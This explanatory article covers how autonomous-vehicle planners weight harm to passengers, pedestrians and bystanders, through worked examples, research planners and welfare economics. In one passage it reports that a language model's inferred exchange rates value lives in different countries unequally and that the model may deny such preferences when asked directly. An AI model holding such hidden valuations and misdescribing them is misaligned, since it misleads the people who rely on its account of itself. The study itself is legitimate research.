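# Fixed numerical weights on harm to different people in machine decisions

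## What does it mean to put a fixed weight on someone's harm?

A self-driving car chooses where to go many times a second, and most of its options carry some small chance of hurting someone. One way to program this choice is to give each person the car might hurt a fixed number, called a party weight. For each option, the software multiplies the expected harm to each person by that person's weight and adds up the results, then picks the option with the lowest total. A car that gives its passenger a weight of 2 and everyone else a weight of 1 will accept up to two units of expected harm to a pedestrian to spare the passenger one unit.

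The idea comes from control engineering, where such weights are routine. Engineers write a cost function, a formula that gives each possible action a number, and a computer looks for the action with the smallest number. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, start from a steering controller whose cost function has two weighted terms. One adds up how far the car strays from its intended path, and the other adds up how sharply the steering moves. Raising the weight on steering makes the ride gentler but lets the car drift a little further off the path.

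Trade-offs of this kind become controversial when they involve harm to people rather than smoothness and accuracy. Gerdes and Thornton note that choosing whatever minimises a cost function is the direct counterpart of consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge an act right or wrong by its outcomes. Critics of consequentialism have long doubted that one person's injury can simply be offset against another's. They have also often pointed to duties that depend on something other than outcomes, such as what people owe to someone they have put in danger. The same doubts apply to a car that adds up weighted harms.

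### From trajectories to a total

The calculation begins with a list of trajectories, which are paths with speeds that the vehicle could follow over the next few seconds. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021) point out in *Autonomous Driving Ethics* that the list has no default entry. Staying in the lane is one computed option among many, so the software cannot choose to do nothing, as a person at a railway switch can.

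For each trajectory, the software estimates the chance that it injures each person nearby. It multiplies that chance by a number for how bad the injury would be, which gives the person's expected harm, and multiplies again by the person's party weight. Then it adds across people and keeps the trajectory with the smallest sum:

C(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ × pᵢ(a) × hᵢ(a)

Here a is a trajectory and i indexes the people who might get hurt. The probability that trajectory a injures person i is pᵢ(a), the severity of that injury is hᵢ(a), and the party weight is wᵢ. Probability and severity change with the trajectory. The weight is fixed, meaning that it does not change with the trajectory or with anything that happened before the calculation began.

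The three ingredients need different kinds of support. Probability is a forecast, and Geisslinger and colleagues trace its errors to noisy or blocked sensors, mistakes in recognising and locating other road users, and wrong guesses about where those people will go. Crash records will eventually show whether the forecast is well calibrated. The forecast is also made from the car's perspective. The car can estimate the risk it poses to a cyclist, but not every risk the cyclist faces from other traffic. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) argues that a plan which minimises risk as the car computes it may raise the risk as seen from another road user's perspective.

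Severity is meant to be a measurement. It comes from a severity scale, a set of numbers for how bad injuries are compared with one another, whoever suffers them. In practice, the car has little information for estimating severity. It can estimate the type of road user, the masses, the difference in speed and the angle of impact, but Geisslinger and colleagues observe that it cannot tell how many people are in another vehicle or whether that vehicle has airbags. Because of limits like these, Gerdes and Thornton conclude that a car may do better to concentrate on avoiding collisions than to predict who would suffer which injuries.

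The party weight is a moral judgement. No amount of crash data could show that a passenger should count 1.5 times as much as a pedestrian, or that the two should count the same.

The formula always multiplies severity by party weight, so the two are easy to confuse. Suppose an auditor finds a factor of 3 beside the pedestrian's term. It might mean that the same impact injures an unprotected body three times as badly, or that the programmers think pedestrians matter three times as much. The car behaves identically either way, but only the first claim can be tested. The planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), for instance, treats pedestrians and cyclists differently from people in cars and trucks when it estimates harm, so the difference is a claim about bodies and vehicles.

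### Three manoeuvres

For example, suppose a car carrying one passenger is approaching a pedestrian in the road. It can brake in its lane, swerve into a barrier, or swerve the other way, towards a third party. A third party is someone outside the car who did not create the danger and who gets hurt only if the car redirects it towards them. All the possible injuries are equally severe, so the choice depends only on the probability of each injury and the weight on each person's harm.

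| Manoeuvre | Passenger's risk | Pedestrian's risk | Third party's risk | Total, passenger weight 1 | Total, passenger weight 2 | Total, passenger weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Swerve to the barrier | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 2.02 |
| Swerve the other way | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

With every weight at 1, the barrier has the lowest total, and the passenger bears most of the risk. Raising the passenger's weight while leaving the other two at 1 can change the choice. The pedestrian faces the same risk in both swerves, so the choice between them depends only on the passenger and the third party. Swerving into the barrier puts the passenger at 0.18 more risk than the other swerve does, while the other swerve puts the third party at 0.20 more. The car therefore steers towards the third party once 0.18 times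 the passenger's weight exceeds 0.20, which happens when the weight is above about 1.11.

It keeps doing so until the passenger's weight reaches 8. Braking would further reduce the passenger's risk, from 0.02 to 0.01. It would also cut the third party's risk by 0.20 but raise the pedestrian's by 0.28, a net increase of 0.08 for the people outside the car. Above a weight of 8, the passenger's gain of 0.01 counts for more than the others' loss of 0.08, so the car brakes and leaves the pedestrian with a 30 per cent chance of injury. Gerdes and Thornton write more generally that a car may give pedestrians little protection if it weights its occupants heavily, because hitting a pedestrian usually hurts the occupants less than hitting another vehicle.

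The first of those switches is surprising because a weight of 1.11 seems like a mild preference for one's own passenger, yet in this situation it is enough to move a 20 per cent risk of injury onto a bystander. The effect of a weight depends on how close the options are to each other.

When a cost function counts only harm to people, only the ratios between the weights affect the choice. Multiplying every party weight by ten changes the first set of totals to 3.1, 2.2 and 2.4, and the barrier is still lowest. The ratio between two people's weights is an exchange rate, which is how much harm to one person counts as equal to a unit of harm to the other. At a passenger weight of 8, one percentage point of risk to the passenger counts the same as eight points of risk to anyone else. Real cost functions usually also include terms for things like travel time or comfort, and the size of the party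 weights relative to those terms determines how much risk the car accepts. Multiplying all the party weights by ten while leaving the other terms alone makes the car much more cautious, but the ratios between the party weights still determine who bears the risk.

In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) describe a dial that the passenger uses to set the ratio. A setting of 0.6 gives the passenger's life a weight of 0.6 and the life of a person outside the car a weight of 0.4, so the passenger counts 1.5 times as much. In their example, swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 0.9 chance of killing someone outside. Multiplying each chance by its weight gives 0.30 for swerving and 0.36 for going straight, so the car swerves. If the chance of killing the person outside falls to 0.7, the figure for going straight drops to 0.28 and the car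 goes straight, although it would still have swerved under equal weights.

At an extreme setting, where the passenger's life counts 99 times as much as anyone else's, the car will drive on and kill another person for certain rather than expose the passenger to a 2 per cent chance of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would excuse this, and they leave it to legislators and courts to decide how far a setting may favour the passenger.

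The table of manoeuvres doesn't show how the danger arose. The label "third party" only rules out one person as its source. The pedestrian may have run out against a red light, or may have been lawfully halfway over a crossing when the car came round the corner too fast. Both cases can produce the same nine probabilities, and if they do, the totals match and the car steers towards the same barrier. Many people would want the car to treat the two cases differently. Geisslinger and colleagues criticise trolley-style dilemmas for leaving out how the danger arose, and think it reasonable that a pedestrian who crosses unlawfully should carry more of the risk, but they acknowledge that their own framework doesn't account for responsibility.

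### Weights that nobody wrote down

The weights so far have been numbers that a programmer typed into a formula and an inspector could read, but a system can also behave as though it had weights when its code contains none. Someone who sees the car in the example swerve towards the third party can infer that the passenger's weight is between 1.11 and 8, if they know the nine probabilities and assume that the two people outside the car count equally. Observing more choices can narrow this range.

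Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, works out a precise version for a machine with two options, such as a car that brakes whenever its estimate that a pedestrian is ahead passes some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real pedestrians and also causes more needless stops. If the designer chose the best threshold, then at that point the gain from a slightly lower one exactly balances the loss, and the balance reveals the exchange rate:

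cost of a needless stop ÷ cost of a missed pedestrian = slope × (share of cases with a pedestrian ÷ share without)

The slope is the number of extra percentage points of pedestrians the car detects for each extra percentage point of false alarms. An observer can estimate it by testing the car. In a simulation, Bontempi recovered the ratios he had built into 20 artificial agents.

In an invented example, pedestrians are present in 1 per cent of cases and the slope is 0.5. The equation then implies that a missed pedestrian counts about as much as 198 needless stops. If the same car, with the same software and sensors that work just as well, is moved to a city where pedestrians are present in 10 per cent of cases, the figure falls to 18. Bontempi makes this point with a car trained in the Arizona desert and then driven in the centre of Naples, where a driver who accepts its style implicitly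 puts a lower value on human life than its designers intended.

The method yields only ratios, not absolute values, and with three or more kinds of risk, a single equation can't determine every ratio. It also assumes that the machine is minimising a weighted sum of risks. Applying the equation to a car that obeys a flat prohibition will still produce an apparent ratio, but that ratio may not help predict the car's next decision. Forecasting errors can also distort the inferred weights. A car that often fails to recognise cyclists will pass them too closely, and from outside this looks the same as a car that recognises them but gives them a low weight.

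Inferred weights matter more as machines learn more of their behaviour from data. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes a driving system trained to maximise a reward, which is a cost function with the sign reversed. By default, the reward gives a weight of 0.3 to a term for basic safety and 0.7 to a term learned from human judgements, while a set of hand-written ethical penalties is switched off. These visible weights apply to parts of the formula, not to harm to different people. How the system trades a passenger's safety against a pedestrian's depends on the learned term, so finding out requires testing.

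Language models are a purer case, since they have no harm formula. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports exchange rates inferred from how these models trade off outcomes, including numbers of lives in different countries. The rates for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, put lives in the United States well below lives in China, and those below lives in Pakistan. It is hard to believe that anyone at OpenAI chose that ordering. These rates are not quite fixed weights either, because the researchers fitted curves on which each further life adds less than the one before. In the formula above, the tenth person counts as much as the first.

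### Ordinary driving

Public debate about self-driving cars grew out of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In 2016 the transport researcher Noah Goodall argued for treating the subject as risk management instead, and Contissa and colleagues took up his point when they added probabilities to their dial. In a trolley case there are only two options, and the result of each is certain. A car on the road might have to decide whether to change lanes when it estimates a 90 per cent chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement, a 70 per cent chance that she will run out, and a 98 per cent chance that its blind spot is clear.

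Goodall also worried that, because trolley cases are so improbable, anyone who wants to dismiss the ethics of automated driving can do so by dismissing them. Most drivers will never have to choose whom to kill, but they constantly make small decisions about who bears risk. For example, a driver who edges towards the centre line to give a jaywalker more room accepts a little danger on someone else's behalf. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, likewise say that attention to rare dilemmas can obscure following distances, busy junctions and yielding to pedestrians, which together affect street safety far more.

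In a simple example from Geisslinger and colleagues, a car is driving between a cyclist and a truck. Moving away from the truck makes the passenger safer but leaves the cyclist less room. No one is about to die, and nobody would notice a moral decision being made, but the car has to be somewhere in the lane. Suppose that passing a little closer adds one chance in ten million of injuring the cyclist. Over a billion such passes by a fleet running the same software, about a hundred more cyclists would be injured.

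The three manoeuvres carry over directly to this kind of driving. Dividing every risk in the table by 100,000 leaves the totals in the same order, with the switches still at 1.11 and 8. But the harms are then so small that terms for comfort and travel time can easily outweigh them.

Goodall saw practical advantages in adding up risks. Investigators can retrace the sum after a crash, and engineers can adjust it. It also always produces an answer, whereas strict rules may conflict and leave the car without one. (A rule that excludes an action regardless of the sum is a constraint, and many working planners combine constraints with sums.) He also thought dilemmas were useful as stress tests. In one that Gerdes and Thornton repeat, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and picks the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive. Even if every number in that calculation is accurate, the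 car hits that motorcyclist because they took a precaution.

Goodall questioned whether harm should simply be multiplied by its probability. Under that calculation, a one-in-a-hundred risk of death to each of a hundred people counts the same as one certain death, but societies spend far more to rescue trapped miners than the usual statistical value of a life would justify. He suggested that the value of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more certain. A planner could do this by making the probability term nonlinear and leaving the party weights unchanged, but it would then no longer be minimising expected harm.

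## How have engineers weighted harm to different road users?

Much of the recent argument about how a car should weigh harm concerns a planner that Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp built at the Technical University of Munich. They describe it in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* and have published the code, which other researchers have since modified. The planner assigns weights to four moral principles, such as keeping total risk low and spreading it evenly, rather than to road users directly. Together, the principles determine how much each person's risk counts.

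### Inside the Munich planner

The planner first samples many possible trajectories. For each one, it calculates the expected harm, which the team calls "risk", to every road user it has detected. It gets the probability of a collision from a neural network that predicts each road user's most likely path and a spread of other possible positions around it. The planner ignores other sources of error, such as mistakes in detecting people or in controlling the car.

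The severity, which the team calls "harm", is a number from 0 to 1: the estimated probability that the collision leaves the person with a serious injury. The threshold is MAIS3+, which means that the person's worst injury scores 3 or more on the six-point Abbreviated Injury Scale that crash researchers use. The team fitted its estimates to American crash records, with one curve for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. The main input is the sudden change in speed that each party undergoes:

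Δv_A = m_B ÷ (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

Here m is the mass of each party, v is its speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 10 metres per second. The pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5, so the estimated harm to the pedestrian is far higher.

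The team deliberately left age, sex and property damage out of the harm estimate. It also declined to say whether death is worse than a permanently disabling injury, and counted both as serious.

A trajectory covers several seconds, and the planner takes the highest risk a person faces at any moment as that person's risk for the whole trajectory. Adding up the risk at every moment would count the same danger many times, because the chance of hitting a cyclist at one moment is closely tied to the chance of hitting the same cyclist a moment later.

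The planner then sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity and chooses from the highest level that contains any. A trajectory can't be in the top level if it exceeds a limit that the team calls the maximum acceptable risk. In one of the paper's examples, overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed the limit, so the car stays behind them. If every trajectory exceeds the limit, the planner still has to choose one of them, but it drops comfort and travel time from the cost function and counts only risk to people.

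The part of the cost function that deals with risk has four terms:

Risk cost = w_B × B + w_E × E + w_M × M − w_B × R

B is the average risk across all the road users. E is the average difference in risk between any two of them, so it is large when one person bears much more risk than the others. M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1. Because harm lies between 0 and 1, a higher power makes it smaller, which keeps very improbable crashes from dominating the sum. The team takes M from the political philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off.

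The equality term E can change who gets hurt even when the average weights everyone's risk equally. In the three manoeuvres from the previous section's table, all the injuries are equally severe, so M is the same for each manoeuvre and can't affect the choice.

| Manoeuvre | Average risk (B) | Average difference (E) | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.103 | 0.200 | 0.303 |
| Swerve to the barrier | 0.073 | 0.133 | 0.207 |
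| Swerve the other way | 0.080 | 0.120 | 0.200 |

When the planner uses only average risk, the car swerves into the barrier, as it did when every party weight was 1. Adding the equality term, weighted equally with average risk, makes the car swerve towards the third party instead. This happens whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on average risk, even though no number in the planner favours passengers over bystanders.

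R gives less weight to risk borne by people who are responsible for the danger. Each road user gets a responsibility value, and the risk to someone with a value of 0.4 counts for 0.6 of its usual amount in the average. The value always stays below 1, so everyone's risk still counts. Responsibility can come from breaking a traffic rule or from having had room to avoid the collision, like the rear driver in a rear-end crash. The planner identifies rule violations by working out everywhere a person could lawfully have gone. Drivers of motor vehicles also get a small value whatever they do, because heavy vehicles bring more danger to the road. The paper does not specify how much responsibility each kind of violation should carry. When R is included, the planner's weights are no longer fixed, because they depend partly on what each person did.

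### What the simulations found

The team ran the planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations in the United States, Europe and China. Some scenarios came from recordings of real traffic, and others were written by hand to be dangerous. For comparison, the team also ran a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a "standard" planner that ignored risk. The team gave the principles equal weights but left out responsibility, because the other road users in the simulation don't react to the car.

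Most of the risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the comparison used the 100 highest for each group of road users. Pedestrians and cyclists faced much less risk under the ethical planner than under the selfish one, while the risk to the car's occupants was only slightly higher. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the occupants, because a crash hurts them more.

A planner that minimises a risk score ought to produce lower risk scores, so the simulated crashes are a more independent check. The crash results were less clear. Pedestrians and cyclists suffered about the same harm under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, which the team attributes to inaccuracies in its risk model and the small number of crashes.

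The equal weights were only for the test. The paper does not propose final weights or a value for the maximum acceptable risk. It says road users should agree on these numbers, which may differ between countries.

In *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, Wei and Wang (2023) tried to improve the planner by adding another term, which penalises a trajectory when the total risk to everyone exceeds a reference level. They also changed the network that predicts how road users move. The car completed 78.0 per cent of 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios, up from 70.7 per cent. Total harm fell from 22.35 to 18.16 on their scale, but harm to pedestrians and other vulnerable road users rose from 3.11 to 3.45.

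All of the improvement outside the car therefore went to people in other vehicles, whose harm fell from 7.73 to 4.85. The total alone doesn't show this. Wei and Wang suggest that the weight on their new term may have been too high for vulnerable road users. It's hard to be sure, because they changed the cost function and the prediction network at the same time, and a difference of 0.34 could come from very few crashes.

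In a published reply, Kirchmair and Paulo criticised the Munich planner for not being transparent about how the team chose its principles and how the planner resolves conflicts between them, according to *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025). The principles conflict in the example above, where the manoeuvre with the lowest average risk is not the one with the most equal risks. The weights determine which manoeuvre the planner chooses, but the Munich paper gives no argument for any particular set of weights.

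### Counting risk to the car and risk to others

Leon Tolksdorf and colleagues tested a simpler choice in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, published in February 2026. Their planner has three settings. The egoistic setting minimises only the risk that other road users pose to the car, so other people get a weight of zero. The altruistic setting minimises only the risk that the car poses to them, so the car's occupants get a weight of zero. The collective setting minimises the average of the two risks, so both groups count equally.

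The team ran 683 CommonRoad scenarios, 547 of them at a T-junction and the rest involving merging or driving on an American highway. They repeated the runs with low, moderate and high levels of uncertainty among other road users about what the car would do next. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk cost to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The average of the two kinds of risk was equal or lower throughout.

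In one scenario, the egoistic car turned left at the T-junction before an approaching vehicle reached the junction, while the collective car stopped and let the vehicle pass. Despite this caution, the collective car travelled only about 1 per cent less far than the egoistic one over all the T-junction scenarios. It could also be quite assertive when the other drivers could easily predict what it would do. In a merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap under low uncertainty, but slowed down and took a larger gap under moderate or high uncertainty.

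The altruistic setting did worst. Compared with the collective setting, it put the car at much more risk without consistently making other people much safer. At the T-junction, it even left the car 3 to 12 per cent closer, on average, to the nearest other vehicle than the egoistic setting did. A collision involves at least two parties, so a setting that ignores danger to the car may also reduce the distance that protects others.

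These percentages are changes in a risk cost, not in the number of people hurt. This measure depends on the energy of a possible collision and doesn't estimate injuries, so it barely reflects how much worse a crash is for a cyclist than for a driver. The other vehicles also follow fixed paths, whereas real drivers would brake for a car that turned in front of them and might learn to expect a cautious car to wait. The study gives some reason to think that a car can make others safer with a modest increase in risk to its occupants, but it tested only equal weights and the two extremes.

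### Claims and thresholds

Under the Ethical Valence Theory, each road user has a moral claim on how the car behaves. Evans, de Moura and colleagues designed the theory in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) for emergencies, when every available action would endanger someone or break a traffic rule. An ordinary planner drives the car at other times.

In the scheme proposed by Evans and colleagues, everyone has a claim to safety, which is stronger the more badly the collision would injure them. Each person also has a valence, a rank that reflects how much importance society attaches to protecting them. In the paper's example, young pedestrians rank highest and adults in vehicles rank lowest. Evans and colleagues note that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving rejects distinctions based on age or other personal features, which would leave little to rank people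 by except whether they are walking, cycling or in a vehicle.

A rule called a moral profile then decides between the claims. Under "risk-averse altruism", the car protects the person with the highest valence unless this would put its own passengers at risk of severe injury. Under "threshold egoism", it protects its passengers unless this would put someone with a higher valence at risk of severe injury. The threshold for severe injury is a change in speed of 7.78 metres per second for a frontal crash between vehicles and 6.94 metres per second for a pedestrian.

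The paper applies both profiles to a car carrying one young passenger and two adults that must hit a young pedestrian, an oncoming car or a wall.

| Moral profile | At 54 km/h | At 27 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruism | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| Threshold egoism | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, 54 km/h, the cars don't behave as their profile names suggest. The altruistic car drives into the pedestrian because hitting the wall would severely injure its passengers. The egoistic car avoids the pedestrian because the impact would severely injure the pedestrian.

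In this case, risk-averse altruism makes the same choices as a weighted sum could, though these rules look quite unlike one. Evans and colleagues calculate an expected harm for the car's occupants, the pedestrian and the people in the oncoming car. Suppose a car added these up, giving everyone outside it a weight of 1. If it gave its own occupants a weight between about 1.25 and 1.34, it would hit the pedestrian at the higher speed and the wall at the lower one, as risk-averse altruism does. To match the choices of threshold egoism, the weight would have to be below about 1.25 at the higher speed and above about 1.34 at the lower one, which is impossible with a single weight unless the people in the oncoming car count for much less than the pedestrian.

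Evans and colleagues also try to avoid adding up harms to different people. They draw on contractualism, a family of moral theories on which each person's objection to a principle must be judged on its own. But they need some way to rank vehicles with several people inside, so they give preference to the one with more people of high rank. The oncoming car, with one young and one old passenger, outranks the car with one young passenger and two adults.

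A designer can explain a threshold in a sentence, but it makes the car's behaviour change abruptly. Predicted speed changes just below and just above the limit can lead to opposite choices about whom to hit, although the injuries would be nearly identical and the car's estimate might easily be wrong by more than the difference between the two predictions. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their profiles switch sharply from protecting one party to protecting the other, and that many compromises between the two are possible.

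### Weights on people who aren't in danger

Suryana and colleagues apply weights to a more ordinary problem, in which a car is behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a road where double solid lines forbid overtaking. The oncoming lane is empty. The car can stay behind or overtake with a small, medium or large gap.

Their method gives each trajectory three scores between 0 and 1, from the standpoints of a driver, a cyclist and a policymaker. The driver's score falls as the delay grows. The cyclist's falls when the car passes too closely or follows closely for too long, and the policymaker's falls when the car crosses the centre line. The method multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The policymaker isn't on the road, so the policymaker's weight measures the importance of obeying the law and isn't a party weight.

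With equal weights, overtaking with a small gap scores highest and staying behind the cyclist scores lowest. Small changes in the weights can change which option scores highest, as a passenger weight of 1.11 did in the three-manoeuvre example. Suryana and colleagues take this as a reason to set weights carefully and openly.

But equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. The formula for the policymaker's score has its own constant, which sets how fast the score drops as the car moves over the line. With the paper's value, a car one metre over the line still scores 0.82 for legality. Someone who thinks any crossing of a solid line is illegal would score it 0, and could then get a different winner with the same weights. Suryana and colleagues recognise that some people, such as police officers, may see compliance as a yes-or-no matter.

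To prevent designers from leaving anyone out, they also multiply the total by a "balance" factor, which is lower when the weights are more unequal and zero if anyone's weight is zero. A designer can use the factor to see that the weights are lopsided. But for a given set of weights, it is the same for all four trajectories, so it can't change which one the car chooses unless it reduces every score to zero.

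### Working backwards to a weight

This method can also be used in reverse to infer the range of weights that would explain the trajectory a car chose, as with the three manoeuvres.

Researchers can do something similar with systems that learn to drive by maximising a reward. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on such systems and developed eight checks for finding mistakes in a reward. One check is to find indifference points, where a risky option and a safe one have the same expected reward. Suppose a reward gives 1 point for finishing a trip, takes away 100 for a crash and gives 0 for staying parked. Driving and staying parked are equally good when the chance of a crash is 1 in 101. A system that maximised this reward would therefore set off if the chance of a crash were 1 in 150.

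An engineer who wrote "minus 100" may not have intended the tolerance for risk it implies. Knox and colleagues compare this implied tolerance with what people would accept, and most of the published reward functions they tested failed the check. If a reward function has separate penalties for injuring a passenger and injuring a pedestrian, the ratio of the penalties likewise implies a relative weight for the two people. If it has no penalty for injuring pedestrians, their implied weight is zero.

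Some of the hidden trade-offs come from reward terms unrelated to harm. In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward included hints about how to drive, such as a penalty for changing lanes. Designers add these hints to speed up learning. But a lane-change penalty also lowers the reward for moving over to give more room to a pedestrian ahead who is behaving unpredictably.

*Utility Engineering* derived its exchange rates for language models by repeatedly asking a model which of two outcomes it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The study also swapped the order of the options, so that a habit of answering "A" would look like indifference. It then gave each outcome a score, chosen so that the gap between two scores predicted how often the model preferred one outcome to the other.

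To compare lives in different countries, they fitted a curve to the scores for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of lives, and a and b are constants for each country. Setting two countries' curves equal shows how many lives in one country the model treats as worth a given number in the other. GPT-4o treated about ten lives in the United States as worth one in Japan. The researchers note that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

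A single ratio like ten to one can mislead, because the ratio is constant only if both countries have the same value of a. For example, if a were 1 for the first country and 2 for the second, and b were zero for both, one life in the first would be worth one in the second, but 100 lives in the first would be worth ten in the second.

It is also unclear how well such answers predict what a model would do. In a separate test with open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest score more than 60 per cent of the time. This suggests the scores reflect more than how models answer questionnaires, but choosing a painting is very different from choosing who bears a physical risk. Because no one set the exchange rates by hand, they can't be edited directly. The researchers retrained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match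 the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

All the driving results here come from simulations or worked examples of research methods, so they are not evidence of how any company's cars weigh harm. Suryana and colleagues hope that regulators could use their approach to check a commercial car's planned behaviour without seeing its source code. They based their cyclist scenario on a real Tesla running Full Self-Driving Beta, the company's driver-assistance software, which stayed behind a cyclist on a no-passing road where a human driver overtook. Either a very high weight on obeying the law or an absolute rule against crossing the line would explain the Tesla's behaviour. A regulator could try to tell which by lengthening the wait, because a car using a weight might eventually overtake, while one following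 an absolute rule never would.

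## Can harms to different people be measured on one scale?

A regulator who found that a car gives double weight to harm to pedestrians would still need to know what the car counts as harm. The weight is meaningful only if harm to the passenger and harm to the pedestrian are measured in the same unit. If harm means a loss of welfare, or how well someone's life goes for them, it isn't obvious that such a unit exists. Economists have argued since the 1930s over whether anyone can compare welfare between people, and they call these interpersonal comparisons.

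### Rankings and amounts

The British economist Lionel Robbins raised this problem when he criticized a common argument for redistributing wealth. According to that argument, an extra pound brings less satisfaction to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving it from the rich person to the poor one should raise total satisfaction. Robbins objected that nobody can observe how much satisfaction someone else gets. The comparison might be a reasonable moral assumption, but he didn't think it was a scientific finding.

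In 1951 Kenneth Arrow showed the limits of making group decisions without comparing how much options help or harm different people. He considered rules that combine each person's ranking of three or more options into one group ranking. He wanted a rule that works for any set of individual rankings, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options using only how people rank those two. The only rules that meet these conditions make one person a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

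Part of the problem is that rankings leave out how much is at stake for each person. Suppose the three people in the first section's table voted on whether the car should brake or swerve towards the third party. The passenger and the third party would outvote the pedestrian, and the car would brake. But braking lowers the passenger's risk by only one percentage point and raises the pedestrian's by 28.

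Arrow's result doesn't rule out a weighted sum, because a weighted sum uses amounts of harm. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get such amounts for a single person from their choices between gambles. Suppose Ana, a passenger, would accept up to a 2 per cent chance of death to avoid a certain broken leg. On a scale from 0 for being unhurt to 100 for death, her broken leg scores 2. Ben, a pedestrian, would accept up to a 5 per cent chance of death, so his broken leg scores 5.

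We can't conclude from these choices that a broken leg is worse for Ben than for Ana. It would be if death were equally bad for both of them, but none of their choices shows that. Ben may be much older and have less to lose by dying. The 0 and the 100 are arbitrary, like the numbers given to the freezing and boiling points of water on a Celsius thermometer. Each person's choices show only how large one of their own losses is compared with another, so they provide no rate for converting Ana's losses into Ben's.

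### When "counts double" means nothing

Without a conversion rate, a party weight has no clear meaning either. For any positive number k:

w × u = (w ÷ k) × (k × u)

Here u is a person's harm and w is their weight. If Ben's broken leg scores 5 and his weight is 2, it adds 10 to the total. If all his harm scores are doubled, so that his death scores 200 instead of 100 and his broken leg scores 10, a weight of 1 gives the same total. Both versions of the software would make the same choice in every situation. An engineer could describe the first as counting pedestrians double and the second as counting everyone equally, and neither description would be more accurate.

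The auditor in the first section could test whether an impact injures a pedestrian three times as badly. If harm means lost welfare instead of physical injury, the auditor can't test a ratio like this until someone chooses a common unit for different people's welfare.

A weighted sum doesn't need every kind of comparison, however. The choice between trajectories a and b depends only on differences:

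C(a) − C(b) = Σᵢ wᵢ × [uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(b)]

Here uᵢ(a) is the expected harm to person i from trajectory a. Adding 50 to all of Ben's scores doesn't change the decision, because the 50 cancels out when trajectories are compared. The software therefore has to compare how big a loss a broken leg is for Ana and for Ben, but not how good their lives are overall. In economists' terms, it must compare units but not levels. A rule that favoured whoever was worst off would need to compare levels.

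In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Amartya Sen argued for using inexact comparisons of welfare between people. Hardly anyone doubts, for example, that the Romans lost more from the burning of Rome than Nero gained from any pleasure he took in it. Sen suggested trying a range of possible conversion rates between different people's gains and losses, and seeing which conclusions hold for all of them.

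His approach settles some of the choices in the three-manoeuvre example. If every party weight is 1 and the same injury might cause one person up to 25 per cent more welfare loss than another, swerving into the barrier is still better than braking. Braking would be better only if an injury caused the passenger at least 47 per cent more loss than the pedestrian. The choice between the two swerves stays open because it depends on a difference of 11 per cent, which is within the 25 per cent range. If the losses might differ by a factor of two, any of the three manoeuvres could have the lowest total.

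### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi offered an argument that reasonable people have to use weighted sums. Mongin (1994) quotes his claim that the result relies "merely on Pareto-optimality" and on the usual standards of rational choice. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem for a fixed group of people and a set of gambles over what happens to them. It has three conditions:

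- For each person, the ranking of gambles from better to worse obeys expected utility theory. Among other things, mixing the same extra possibility into two gambles never reverses their order.
- The overall ranking of gambles, which takes everyone into account, obeys the same theory.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this the Pareto condition.

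According to the theorem, the overall ranking must match a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with every weight positive. Under the Pareto condition, two gambles that are equally good for each person are equally good overall, so overall value depends only on each person's expected utility. If a fair coin decides between two gambles, each person's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two gambles, and the overall value must be halfway too. Only a weighted sum always behaves this way, apart from an added constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

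So anyone who accepts the conditions has to rank trajectories as if using fixed weights. But Greaves reports an argument against the conditions from Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, that we should defer to people about their tastes but not about facts. If everyone prefers a gamble only because they have the probabilities wrong, their agreement is a poor reason to take it. Other critics deny that the overall ranking should follow expected utility theory.

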